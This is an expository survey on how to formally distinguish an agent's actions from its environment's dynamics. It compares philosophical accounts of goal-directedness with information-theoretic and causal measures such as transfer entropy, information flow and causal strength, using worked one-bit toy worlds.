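# Goal-directedness and the distinction between an agent's actions and its environment's dynamics

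## What is the problem in telling an agent's actions from its environment's dynamics?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains a system's behaviour. A person who walks to the bottom of a valley to fetch water is goal-directed, but a stone that rolls to the same spot is not. Researchers in cybernetics, artificial life, robotics and the philosophy of action have tried to state this difference formally. Most of their proposals begin by dividing the world into an agent, which acts, and an environment with its own dynamics, meaning the regular ways it changes, partly in response to the agent and partly regardless of it. How much the agent contributed to an outcome then depends on how much of that outcome the environment would have produced anyway.

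Philosophers study a closely related problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the theory of action by contrasting what people do with what merely happens to them, and asks what makes the difference. The question is harder in a mathematical model, because the model usually contains a complete rule for everything that happens in it.

### One law for everything

*Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* (Biehl and Polani, 2015) explains the problem in terms of physics, which describes the universe as a collection of possible states and a law that takes each state to the next. The law covers every change, but it doesn't distinguish changes that an agent makes from changes that just happen. Most notions of agency need this distinction, because they require that an agent can "make something happen" and not only have things happen to it. People have often drawn the distinction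 wrongly, as when they attributed thunder and wind to gods.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, presents this as a dilemma. It seems that an agent cannot really make something happen if the laws of physics determine it. The same laws hold in a cubic metre of space with a human in it and in one without, yet the two differ somehow. Biehl's example of a difference is that the volumes containing humans are usually much more dangerous. Probabilistic laws do not resolve the dilemma, since a law that fixes the probability of every next state leaves as little for an agent to add as a law that fixes the state itself.

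The same tension appears in multivariate Markov chains, which are far simpler than physics. A multivariate Markov chain is a set of variables that update together at each step, each by a rule that depends only on the present values. A famous example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, in which small patterns called gliders travel across the board. Every cell follows the same rule, including the cells under a glider, even though the glider seems to move itself. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) accept that no pattern in such a chain can bring about anything beyond what the rules already bring about. They therefore look for a difference in what an observer could predict, rather than for an extra causal power.

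If actions exist in a lawful world, they are some of its lawful events, and the task is to say which ones. A wrong answer can count too many events as actions or too few.

### Too much credit and too little

The ball in the bowl is the standard example of a system given too much credit for goal-directedness. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* examines a tradition, whose main figure is the philosopher Ernest Nagel, that identifies goal-directed systems by their behaviour. Such a system reaches the same end state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. The organs that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water pass this test, but so does the ball in the bowl. Nagel himself admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would pass.

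Bedau then gives counterexamples to the proposed repairs. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature has no goal, yet it satisfies the requirement that at least two independent variables govern the system. Putting a magnet under a pendulum's steel bob satisfies the requirement that two independent forces restore the end state. Nagel's last attempt was to require that the system's own structure, and not natural law alone, balance the disturbing and restoring forces, as the governor does in a steam engine. But the marble's balance also depends on structure, since slicing the sides off the bowl destroys it just as dismantling the governor destroys the engine's. Saying that a system has a goal when somebody takes an interest in its end state also fails, because caring where the marble comes to rest does not give the marble a goal.

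Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive account of goal-directedness will work, and that goal-directedness involves value. His counterexamples support a narrower conclusion, because the conditions that fail all treat the marble and the bowl, or the engine and the governor, as one system. They describe how the forces in that system balance, but don't identify which part of it does the steering.

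The opposite error is to miss an agent because its actions don't correlate with the quantity they control. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that holds a quantity q at zero. Here q = O + D, where O is the controller's output and D is a disturbance, and the controller changes O at a rate proportional to the error. A thermostat works similarly, with heating as the output and the weather as the disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between O and q was 0.002, although O acts on q directly. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between O and D was −0.999, although D influences O only through q. An observer who judged the controller's influence by the correlation between O and q would conclude that it had none, and would be more confident of this the better the controller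 worked.

Kennaway contrasts his controller with the ball in the bowl. Under a steady push, the ball settles a little off-centre, and its displacement and the restoring pull of gravity are both proportional to the push. His controller brings the error back to zero. This is a real difference, but it doesn't hold for every controller. If the output is simply proportional to the error, O = −kq, then q = D/(1 + k), so the remaining displacement is proportional to the push, as it is for the ball.

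### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a widely used definition of an agent as any system that meets three conditions.

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does so by building and repairing its own membrane.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment.
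- Normativity: the system regulates that exchange by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

A system can meet all, some or none of the three conditions. A gas in a container meets none. A person with a Parkinsonian tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but no norm governs the movement. A kitten warmed by its mother has its needs met but is not the source of the warmth. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three.

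Asymmetry bears most directly on the division between action and dynamics, and it proves hard to pin down. One could say that the agent supplies the energy. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements of its wings. One could say that changes in the agent statistically precede changes in the environment. But a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it differ only for a split second, after which gravity and air resistance dominate in both cases. Barandiaran and his co-authors therefore settle for something weaker than causation. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions under which they interact:

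dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The top two equations are symmetrical because each side influences the other. The last one is asymmetrical because, for some interval T, the agent's state changes a parameter p of the interaction itself. The diver's muscles change S, which ends the contact with solid ground, and from then on both bodies follow the equations of free fall. An agent is a system that modulates its interaction in this way systematically and repeatedly, while the environment typically does not.

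The word "typically" matters because the state S that changes p is itself a product of the equation for dS/dt, which includes E. The environment is therefore among the earlier causes of what the diver's muscles do, and the equations show where the modulation happens but not that it starts there. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that interaction between agent and environment on a single level can never explain how an action begins, because any such explanation is either circular or an infinite regress. It looks for the beginning in a second level of law inside the agent. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise argues that self-maintaining systems have their own kind of causality, with actions in place of events, norms in place of laws and goals in place of equilibria.

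Researchers also disagree about individuality. Barandiaran and his co-authors argue that the system must define its own boundary, because an observer who defined it would need another observer to define theirs. In much formal work, the experimenter specifies the boundary instead, as in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026).

### The perception-action loop

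Once someone has drawn a boundary between agent and environment, they usually model what crosses it with a perception-action loop. Biehl traces the idea to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in 1920 and its modern versions to the 1990s and 2000s. The loop is a causal graph in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another wherever the first directly influences the second. Each node has a mechanism, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values at the nodes pointing to it.

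Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, represent the loop between agent and world as a graph with three kinds of node: the agent's sensor, its actuator and the rest of the system. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) adds a memory. At each step, the state of the world sets the sensor reading. The agent then selects an action using its memory, which carries traces of earlier readings. The action and the current state of the world together produce the next state. Unrolled in time, the graph has no cycles, because every arrow points from earlier to later.

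The agent influences the world only through the action node. Biehl and Polani's 2017 paper shows how to construct such a node when a model has only a memory process and an environment process. Each action is a group of all the memory states that have the same effect on the environment's next state. Adding these nodes provably leaves the probabilities of everything else unchanged, so they only make an existing influence explicit. The construction also works for any two interacting processes, regardless of which one is called the agent.

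Where the action ends is also a matter of convention. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) treats the unreliable step from a motor signal to a movement as part of the environment, so a robot's action is the signal to turn its wheels, and a skid belongs to the environment's dynamics. Misclassifying part of the environment as an action can distort measures of control. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) built a toy world in which one variable ran on an outside schedule. A standard measure of control was 1 bit when he treated the schedule as an action and 0 when he treated it as part of the environment.

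For a single turn of the loop three variables are enough: X for the present state of the environment, A for what the agent does and Y for the state that follows. A is the action variable, the variable through which the agent affects the rest of the world. The rule P(Y | X, A) is the environment dynamics. The rule P(A | X) is the policy. A blind policy chooses actions independently of X; a sighted policy does not. Someone who records only X and Y sees a blend of the two rules:

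P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(A = a | X) · P(Y | X, A = a)

The problem of attribution is that many different pairs of policy and dynamics give the same blend. This is why checking whether "the environment would have done it anyway" requires knowing P(Y | X, A) for actions that the agent never takes.

### Information and intervention

Most attempts to separate an agent's actions from its environment's dynamics use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The survey chapter *Empowerment* (2013) lists the basic formulas. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value. The entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.81 bits for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits, and 1.58 bits remain once we know whether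 the number is odd or even.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the entropy of Y minus the entropy that remains once X is known. The throw of a fair die has 2.58 bits of entropy, and 1.58 bits remain once you know whether it is odd or even, so the mutual information between the throw and its parity is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z), is the information X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z. If two neighbours write down the result of the same fair coin toss, their notes share 1 bit, but either note adds 0 bits about the other for someone who saw the toss.

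The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same values: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as P gives more probability to outcomes that Q makes unlikely. If P describes a coin that lands heads three times in four and Q a fair coin, the divergence is 0.19 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.21 bits, so the order matters.

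*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) sets three requirements for agency, where S is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. The agent must have a choice of actions, so H(A | S) must be above zero. Its actions must affect the next state, so I(A;S′ | S) must be above zero. There must also be a difference between how well one can predict forwards and backwards in time. The choice requirement is contestable. A thermostat whose setting follows with certainty from the temperature has zero conditional entropy, so it fails this requirement even if it works well.

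None of these formulas specifies which variable causes which. As Klyubin and his co-authors point out, mutual information is the same from X to Y as from Y to X. Establishing the direction requires intervention, which means setting a variable from outside the system instead of observing its value. The usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(A = a). Suppose it rains on half of all days and a barometer reads low on exactly those days. The probability of rain given a low reading is then 1, but if someone pushes the needle down by hand, written do(low), the probability of rain is still 1/2.

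### Three one-bit worlds and four agents

A small example with three possible worlds shows the difficulty. At each step, a new fair random bit X appears, the agent picks a bit A, and a bit Y results. The goal is Y = 0. In the drain world, Y is 0 whatever the agent does. In the copy world, Y = A. In the XOR world, Y = X xor A, which is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

Four agents act in these worlds. The constant agent always picks 0, and the coin agent picks at random. The reflex agent copies what it sees, A = X. The alternating agent picks 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on from a random starting point. Only the reflex agent has a sighted policy. The alternating agent and the coin agent look alike at any single step, since each is equally likely to pick 0 or 1 whatever X is, but the alternating agent's last bit determines its next one.

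| Agent | Drain (Y = 0) | Copy (Y = A) | XOR (Y = X xor A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (A = 0) | always | always | half the time |
| Coin (A random) | always | half the time | half the time |
| Reflex (A = X) | always | half the time | always |
| Alternating | always | half the time | half the time |

Six of the twelve pairings reach the goal at every step, but for different reasons. In the drain world, the environment reaches the goal whatever the agent does, just as a bowl brings a marble to the bottom. In the copy world, the constant agent's bit determines the outcome, but the agent takes in no information, and a switch stuck at 0 would do as well. The reflex agent in the XOR world comes closest to what people mean by control, since it has to observe X in order to cancel it. But because it succeeds, Y never changes and so correlates with nothing, which means that correlations with Y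 don't reveal the agent's control, as with Kennaway's controller.

Observation alone can't show whether a success is due to the agent or to its environment. The reflex agent produces the same record in the drain world as in the XOR world, with X varying, A matching X, and Y staying at 0. The constant agent also produces the same record in the drain world as in the copy world. The success depends on the agent in the XOR and copy worlds but not in the drain world, and more data of the same kind would not reveal this difference. Flipping A by hand would reveal it, because Y changes in the copy and XOR worlds but stays at 0 in the drain world.

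An agent can also have an effect without having a goal. In the copy world, the coin agent completely determines Y but reaches the goal half the time.

Carter recounts a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which a driver coasts downhill without touching the controls, content with the car's speed and direction. Frankfurt counts the coasting as purposive because the driver would make adjustments if something interfered with the car's course. No agent in the drain world could make such adjustments, since no choice of A can alter Y. If the drain could develop a fault that the agent was able to correct, but the fault never occurred, the record of what happened would be the same. Yet the agent would now have a claim to credit, based entirely on corrections it never had to make.

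## Can a passive observer recognise an action?

Flipping A by hand would reveal the agent's contribution in the one-bit worlds, but an observer often cannot intervene, as when watching a distant animal through binoculars. Biehl and Polani asked in 2015 which sequences of observations would look to such an observer like the work of an agent. They defined only the appearance of action and of goal-directedness, leaving aside what really causes the observations and whether a single individual is behind them.

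### Surprise and pattern

The observer receives observations s₁, s₂ and so on, and at each step t has a memory state mₜ. An apparent action occurs when the same observation and the same memory come up at two different times, r and t, and something different follows:

(sᵣ, mᵣ) = (sₜ, mₜ), but (sᵣ₊₁, mᵣ₊₁) ≠ (sₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁)

If the same observation and memory are followed by different observations on different occasions, nothing the observer sees or remembers explains the difference, so the observer suspects a hidden mechanism. Biehl and Polani assume that the observer takes every sign of a hidden mechanism for an action. The amount of apparent action is then the conditional entropy H(S′ | S, M), where S is the present observation, M is the observer's memory and S′ is the next observation. This entropy is zero if S and M always determine S′.

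Biehl and Polani define apparent goal-directedness as the number of bits that a compression program such as gzip saves on the whole record. They reason that a strategy leaves a pattern, and any pattern makes a record easier to compress. Under their definition, a sequence appears to contain an agent only if it has both properties, and they test this on three cases.

A Brownian particle, such as a speck of pollen jostled by water molecules, moves differently each time it returns to the same place. It shows a lot of apparent action, but its path can hardly be compressed.

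A thrown ball's flight is highly compressible because the equations of motion summarise it. Whether the ball appears to act depends on the observer's memory. Suppose its height at successive moments is 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 metres. An observer without memory sees a height of 3 metres followed once by 4 and once by 0, which counts as an apparent action, and H(S′ | S) is 0.5 bits. An observer who remembers the previous height can tell the two moments apart, because the ball came from 0 in one case and from 4 in the other. Two successive heights give the ball's speed as well as its position, so the apparent action disappears.

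A thief guessing the combination of a safe starts each attempt from the same position and then does something new, so there are apparent actions. The guesses also follow a modest pattern, because the thief never tries a combination twice. With 100 possible combinations, ruling out repeats shortens a list of 100 guesses from about 664 bits to about 525.

The thief's case also shows how the two requirements conflict. A more methodical thief who tries 00, 01, 02 and so on produces a far more compressible record, but an observer who remembers the last attempt can predict the next one, so the attempts no longer appear to be actions. Better memory has the same effect in other cases. An observer who remembers the entire past is never in the same state twice, so by this definition even the Brownian particle performs no actions.

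### What a perfect controller leaves behind

Suppose the observer of the one-bit worlds sees only Y. The twelve pairings of agent and world then produce just three kinds of record.

| Record of Y | Pairings that produce it | Apparent action | Compressible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0… | All four agents in the drain world; constant in copy; reflex in XOR | 0 bits | Almost entirely |
| Fair random bits | Coin and reflex in copy; constant, coin and alternating in XOR | 1 bit per step | No |
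| 0, 1, 0, 1… | Alternating in copy | 0 bits | Almost entirely |

None of the twelve pairings shows both apparent action and apparent goal-directedness, so none looks like an agent. Biehl and Polani note that an adversary can fool the observer by being predictable or by relying on luck. The reflex agent in the XOR world is predictable in this sense without trying to deceive the observer.

Any function of Y has the same value for the reflex agent in the XOR world as for any agent in the drain world, however long the record. No measure based on Y alone can therefore distinguish a world with a perfect controller from a world that needs no controller.

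Mistakes by the controller wouldn't necessarily reveal it either. If the reflex agent failed at random on 1% of steps, its record would match that of a drain that leaks on 1% of steps. More generally, for any controller, one can write down an environment without a controller that produces the same sequences of outcomes with the same probabilities.

People often infer that a controller is present from a steady outcome. A house that stays at 20 °C through a freezing week almost certainly has heating. But this inference relies on knowing how an unheated house behaves in winter, so it requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics as well as the indoor temperature.

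### Entities that could have continued differently

In 2017, Biehl and Polani studied the system itself, modelled as a multivariate Markov chain, rather than the observer's record. An entity in such a chain is a pattern spread over space and time, such as the cells that one glider in the Game of Life occupies at each step over its whole history, together with their values. One must choose separately which patterns count as entities.

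An entity of this kind has no freedom left, because its history already includes the results of anything it did. Biehl and Polani therefore compare it with other entities that could have occurred. Entity x performs an action at time t if some entity y, in another possible history of the same chain, meets three conditions:

- x and y occupy the same cells at time t.
- Everything outside those cells is the same in both histories at time t.
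- x and y differ at time t + 1.

Any observer inside the system but outside the entity is in the same state in both histories, so it cannot tell which continuation is coming. These actions are therefore unpredictable to every observer in the entity's surroundings, whereas the 2015 definition depended on one observer's memory.

A truly random event is also unpredictable to everyone, so it counts as an action. Biehl and Polani accept that this is counterintuitive. They hoped that a sensible choice of entities might exclude random events, since the parts of an entity should depend on each other and a random event is independent of everything else. Alternatively, a definition of goal-directedness might exclude them, since independent events seem useless for reaching a goal. Biehl and Polani concede that random number generators, which are useful, may be a counterexample, and they had no formal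 definition of goal-directedness to test.

Biehl tried the first way in his thesis, on two worlds of two bits each, followed for three steps. In one world, the bits never change. A bit that stays at 0 still counts as performing an action, because a bit that stays at 1 could have been in its place with the other bit unaltered. In the other, noisier world, there is a 97% probability that both bits keep their values at each step, and a 1% probability for each of the other three combinations. Biehl counted a pattern as an entity only if every part of it makes the other parts more probable. He still found two entities that were identical at one step, in identical surroundings, and then continued in different cells. Only noise caused this difference, so his criterion had allowed a random event to count as an action.

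Biehl considers requiring an entity's present state to help determine its next one, using a stricter test for what counts as an entity, or accepting randomness as a kind of primitive action. He also considers relying on goal-directedness, which would require an entity's actions to fit its perceptions. A noisy pattern could then perform actions without being an agent. He sees problems with all of these options.

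The one-bit worlds present a different difficulty. If X is the state of the environment and the agent's next bit is its continuation, the coin agent and the alternating agent both perform actions, because the next bit of each can be 0 or 1 for the same X. The constant agent performs none because it has only one possible history, and the reflex agent performs none because X fixes its bit. This follows from Biehl and Polani's result that entity actions exist in a perception-action loop exactly when the environment's present state leaves the agent's next state uncertain, a condition known as non-heteronomy. Also requiring goal-directedness could disqualify the coin agent, but it could not turn the reflex agent's responses into actions.

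### Choice, effect and asymmetry

An observer who records states and actions as well as outcomes has more to work with. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* defines agency as the capacity to choose actions that affect outcomes. Its three conditions are choice (H(A | S) > 0), effect (I(A;S′ | S) > 0) and predictive asymmetry. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, give the formula for the asymmetry:

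ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′)

The first term is the uncertainty in predicting forwards, and the second is the uncertainty in inferring backwards.

The baseline for a system without agency is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its motion can be chaotic, but across 600 simulations the two uncertainties were roughly equal, so ΔH was close to zero. For 21 agents trained to make a simulated animal run, Hafez and colleagues report an average ΔH of −0.56. They interpret the minus sign as greater uncertainty forwards, although by their formula it means greater uncertainty backwards.

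The contrast between pendulum and agents looks like evidence of something distinctive about agency, but most of it follows from the definitions. Writing out both conditional entropies and cancelling what they share leaves

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A)

In a steady state, where S and S′ have the same entropy, this equals −H(A | S). The asymmetry condition then uses the same quantity as the choice condition, with the opposite sign. A pendulum has no action variable, so it must score zero once its statistics are steady. One would expect an average of −0.56 from agents whose actions have about half a bit of unpredictability given the state.

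Outside a steady state, a system with no agent can also have a non-zero asymmetry. Marbles released at random points around a bowl all end up at the bottom, so H(S′) is smaller than H(S) while they settle. ΔH is then negative, as it was for the trained agents. The simulated pendulums lost no energy and never settled, so they were an easy test.

The effect condition also depends on choice, because I(A;S′ | S) can never exceed H(A | S). If the state fixes the action, knowing the action adds no information about the outcome beyond what the state already gives. A deterministic policy that depends only on the recorded state, such as a thermostat's, therefore fails both the choice and effect conditions, and in a steady state it fails all three.

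Requiring variability for agency would rule out some very capable agents. The standard model of sequential choice is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. As *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out, some deterministic policy is always optimal in this model if the agent can observe the full state. Randomising can be strictly better for an agent that sees only part of the state and has no memory, so variability is sometimes a sign of good control. But if agency in general required it, an agent could lose its agency by learning to act optimally.

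In the one-bit worlds, with X as the state and Y as the next state, the conditions select almost the reverse of what one would want. The constant and reflex agents fail the choice condition in every world, and every agent fails the effect condition in the drain world. Only the coin and alternating agents in the copy and XOR worlds meet all three conditions, and all four of these pairings reach the goal only half the time. None of the six pairings that always reach the goal qualifies. If the observer also records the alternating agent's previous bit, that agent no longer qualifies, leaving only the coin agent.

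Hafez and colleagues use a second measure, bipredictability, which is the information that state and action together give about the next state, divided by the total entropy of all three variables:

P = I(S, A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

The researchers prove that bipredictability (P) cannot exceed 0.5. The double pendulum scored between 0.47 and 0.48, and the trained agents scored about 0.33. The researchers attribute the agents' lower scores to their actions depending on their observations. But in the copy world, the coin agent, which observes nothing, also scores exactly 1/3, as does the reflex agent. In the XOR world, the reflex agent scores 0 because the outcome never varies, so there is nothing to predict. The evidence for using bipredictability to detect disturbances is stronger. A monitor that tracked it together with ΔH and its two components detected 89.3% of the disturbances the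 researchers introduced, compared with 44.0% for a monitor that tracked the agents' rewards.

One could defend the choice condition by saying that a capacity to choose concerns the actions open to an agent, not how much its behaviour varies. Tsiokos takes this view. He built a toy world in which the state kept changing but only one action was available, and his measure of control was 0 bits over one, two and three steps. By this standard the reflex agent has a choice, but it never picks the other bit, so an observer can learn what effect that bit would have only by setting A.

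## When is a link between action and outcome causal?

Intervening to set the action A shows whether changing it changes the outcome Y, but not how much of the outcome is due to the action. The mutual information between action and outcome, I(A;Y), is not a reliable measure of this, because it can be high when the action has no effect on the outcome and zero when the action affects the outcome at every step.

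### Where mutual information goes wrong

Mutual information has no direction, and two variables can also have it only because they share a common cause. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes a random bit that two other bits copy. The copies share 1 bit of information, yet changing one has no effect on the other. The same would be true of the reflex agent's action and the outcome if the environment copied X into Y. The action would match the outcome at every step but would not affect it.

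Mutual information can also miss an influence entirely. When the coin agent acts in the XOR world, Y is 0 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, so knowing A doesn't help predict Y, and I(A;Y) = 0. But given X, the action determines Y. H(Y | X) is 1 bit and H(Y | X, A) is 0, so I(A;Y | X) = 1 bit.

This suggests always conditioning on the state of the environment, but the reflex agent then scores 0 in all three worlds, because X already determines its bit. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) shows that, in general, conditional mutual information captures less of a cause's influence the more closely that cause tracks another.

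### Transfer entropy

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy to separate the information that two processes exchange from the information they share because of a common history. It is the information that past actions add about the next outcome for someone who already knows the past outcomes:

T(A→Y) = I(next Y; past A | past Y)

Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction. Schreiber tested it on a simulated row of 100 chaotic units, each influencing only the next. At one coupling strength, the units settled into a repeating pattern and no information passed between them. The transfer entropy was correctly zero, but the mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit. In recordings of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea, Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction, but he cautioned that both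 could be responding to a common trigger.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy doesn't measure a flow of information. In their main example, X is a fresh random bit at each step, and the next Y is the XOR of the present X and the present Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which suggests that X supplies all the information in Y. But the bit comes from the pasts of X and Y jointly, since neither helps predict the next Y on its own. An analyst who started with the past of X and then added the past of Y would attribute the same bit to Y.

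In their other example, two independent random sequences feed an XOR gate. The transfer entropy from each sequence to the output is 0, although together they determine it completely. The coin agent in the XOR world is such a case. Conditioning on X as well raises the action's score to 1 bit, but the same procedure also gives X a score of 1 bit, so the two scores total 2 bits for a one-bit outcome. Conditioning on a variable can increase the information that two others share, and James and colleagues trace the mistake to the idea that it subtracts the variable's influence.

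Transfer entropy also fails to detect an influence when the target's own past is enough to predict its next value. In the copy world, the alternating agent sets every Y, but Y runs 0, 1, 0, 1, so each outcome can be predicted from the last and the transfer entropy is 0. The problem remains when there is noise. Janzing and colleagues analyse two bits that copy each other at every step with occasional errors. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives a transfer entropy of only 0.06 bits, and this falls towards zero as the copying gets more reliable.

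These failures are evidence against using transfer entropy to measure causation, but not against using it to measure prediction. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) argue that predictive transfer and causal effect are distinct concepts that researchers should measure separately.

### Information that two causes carry jointly

Synergy is information about an outcome that two causes carry jointly and neither carries alone. Partial information decomposition tries to separate it from the rest. For an action A and a state X, it divides the information about Y into four parts:

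I(A, X;Y) = R + U_A + U_X + S

R is the redundant information, which either A or X alone would provide. U_A and U_X are the information unique to A and to X, and S is the synergy. The mutual information I(A;Y) equals R + U_A, while the conditional mutual information I(A;Y | X) equals U_A + S. Conditioning on X therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy. For the coin agent in the XOR world, R and U_A must both be zero because I(A;Y) is zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

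The parts are not always easy to find, because there are four unknowns and only three independent equations. Suppose an agent pushes a door half the time, the door is independently unlocked half the time, and it opens only when it is both pushed and unlocked. The push alone gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the door opens, the lock alone gives 0.31, and the two together give 0.81. These figures are consistent with any synergy between 0.19 and 0.50 bits. Fixing the value requires a further definition, such as one of unique information, and no such definition was widely accepted when James and colleagues wrote their critique.

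They suggest that unique information, if someone could measure it properly, might be the right measure of flow. Intrinsic transfer entropy, a later variant that *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) compares with the original, also leaves out synergy. But measuring only unique information would miss some of an agent's effects. The coin agent in the XOR world has no unique information, because its influence is all synergy. The reflex agent in the copy world has none either, because its bit always equals X and the information is all redundant, even though A alone acts on Y. The decomposition uses only observed probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the cause from a variable that merely matches it.

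### Setting variables and cutting arrows

Ay and Polani replace observed probabilities with interventional ones. They compare their approach to putting dye into a river to find out where the water goes. Their information flow from A to Y is

I(A→Y) = Σ p(a) p(y | do(a)) log₂ [p(y | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(y | do(a′))]

The information flow from an action A to an outcome is the mutual information one would find between them after setting A at random, using each value as often as the agent does. To measure the flow with X held fixed, one sets X as well. Replacing observation with intervention also gives a causal version of autonomy, which concerns a system's influence on its own next state.

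Information flow removes the effect of common causes, so the reflex agent scores 0 in the world where the environment copies X into Y. It also distinguishes systems that produce identical records. Suppose two bits start with different values and each copies the other at every step, so they keep swapping values. Two bits that each invert themselves would produce the same sequence. The information flow between the bits is 1 bit when they copy each other and 0 when they invert themselves, whereas the transfer entropy is 0 in both cases.

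But information flow is 0 for the reflex agent in the XOR world. If one sets only A, X remains random, so Y is random too, whatever the value of A. If one also sets X, the agent copies it, so A has no variation to transmit. Janzing and colleagues use this same arrangement, an XOR gate with one input that copies the other, as an objection to information flow. The link from the copy to the gate matters, because without it the gate would not always output 0.

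Their alternative, causal strength, involves cutting an arrow in the causal graph instead of setting a variable. The environment no longer receives the agent's actual action. It receives an independent copy, a value drawn at random with the same overall frequencies. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence between the original probabilities and those after the cut:

C(A→Y) = Σ p(x, a, y) log₂ [P(y | x, a) / Σ P(a′) P(y | x, a′)]

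Janzing and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vaccine that works less well in elderly people, who are also keener to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. For an agent, the cut removes the match between its actions and the circumstances in which it takes them.

The reflex agent in the XOR world owes all its success to this fit. Before the cut, Y is always 0. After the cut, the environment receives a random bit, so Y is 0 only half the time, and the causal strength is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues prove that causal strength equals the conditional mutual information I(A;Y | X) plus a correction that is never negative. The correction is zero for a blind policy, but here it equals the entire 1 bit.

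Because of this result, we can also measure causal strength in practice by letting the agent act at random for a while. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an agent's influence in a state s as the conditional mutual information between its action and the next state, given s. For policies that don't depend on the state, this is the causal strength evaluated at s.

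The table gives the values in bits for a single step of each pairing. Information flow happens to equal the corresponding mutual information in all twelve.

| Pairing | I(A;Y), or flow from A to Y | I(A;Y given X), or flow with X set | Causal strength | Does flipping A change Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent in drain | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Constant in copy or XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin or alternating in copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
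| Coin or alternating in XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Reflex in copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Reflex in XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Causal strength is the only one of these measures that detects the reflex agent's influence in the XOR world. But computing it requires knowing what Y would be if A differed from X, and A never differs from X while the reflex agent is choosing the actions. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that observation cannot supply the probabilities of Y in such cases, even if the causal graph is known. The reflex agent produces the same observations in the drain world, where its causal strength is 0.

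Causal strength also does not divide the credit among several causes. Suppose three agents always vote the same way, yes or no with equal probability, and the majority decides. Replacing any one vote with a random one does not change the outcome, so each agent has a causal strength of 0, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit. In the XOR world, by contrast, the reflex agent's action and the state each have a strength of 1 bit, and so do the two together. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Janzing and colleagues never intended causal strength as a measure of contribution.

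### Influence exercised and influence available

The constant agent in the copy world has a causal strength of 0 even though flipping its bit would flip the outcome. Since the agent always picks 0, its action has no entropy and shares no information with any other variable. Cutting the arrow and feeding in an independent copy of the action also makes no difference, because the copy is always 0 too.

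Causal strength measures how much the actual variation in an agent's behaviour affects the outcome. The constant agent therefore has a causal strength of zero, even though it could change Y by acting differently. Janzing and colleagues call the influence an agent exercises "factual" and the influence it could exercise "potential". They measure potential influence by channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the input could produce, which is also the basis of empowerment. They prefer to measure factual influence, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data.

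The two kinds of influence can differ greatly. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) considers how a lottery affects people's spending. Winning changes a person's spending a great deal, but the mutual information between winning and spending cannot exceed the entropy of winning, which is about 0.00002 bits if one person in a million wins. Whether the lottery matters therefore depends on whether one asks about the effect of winning or about how much of the variation in spending the lottery explains.

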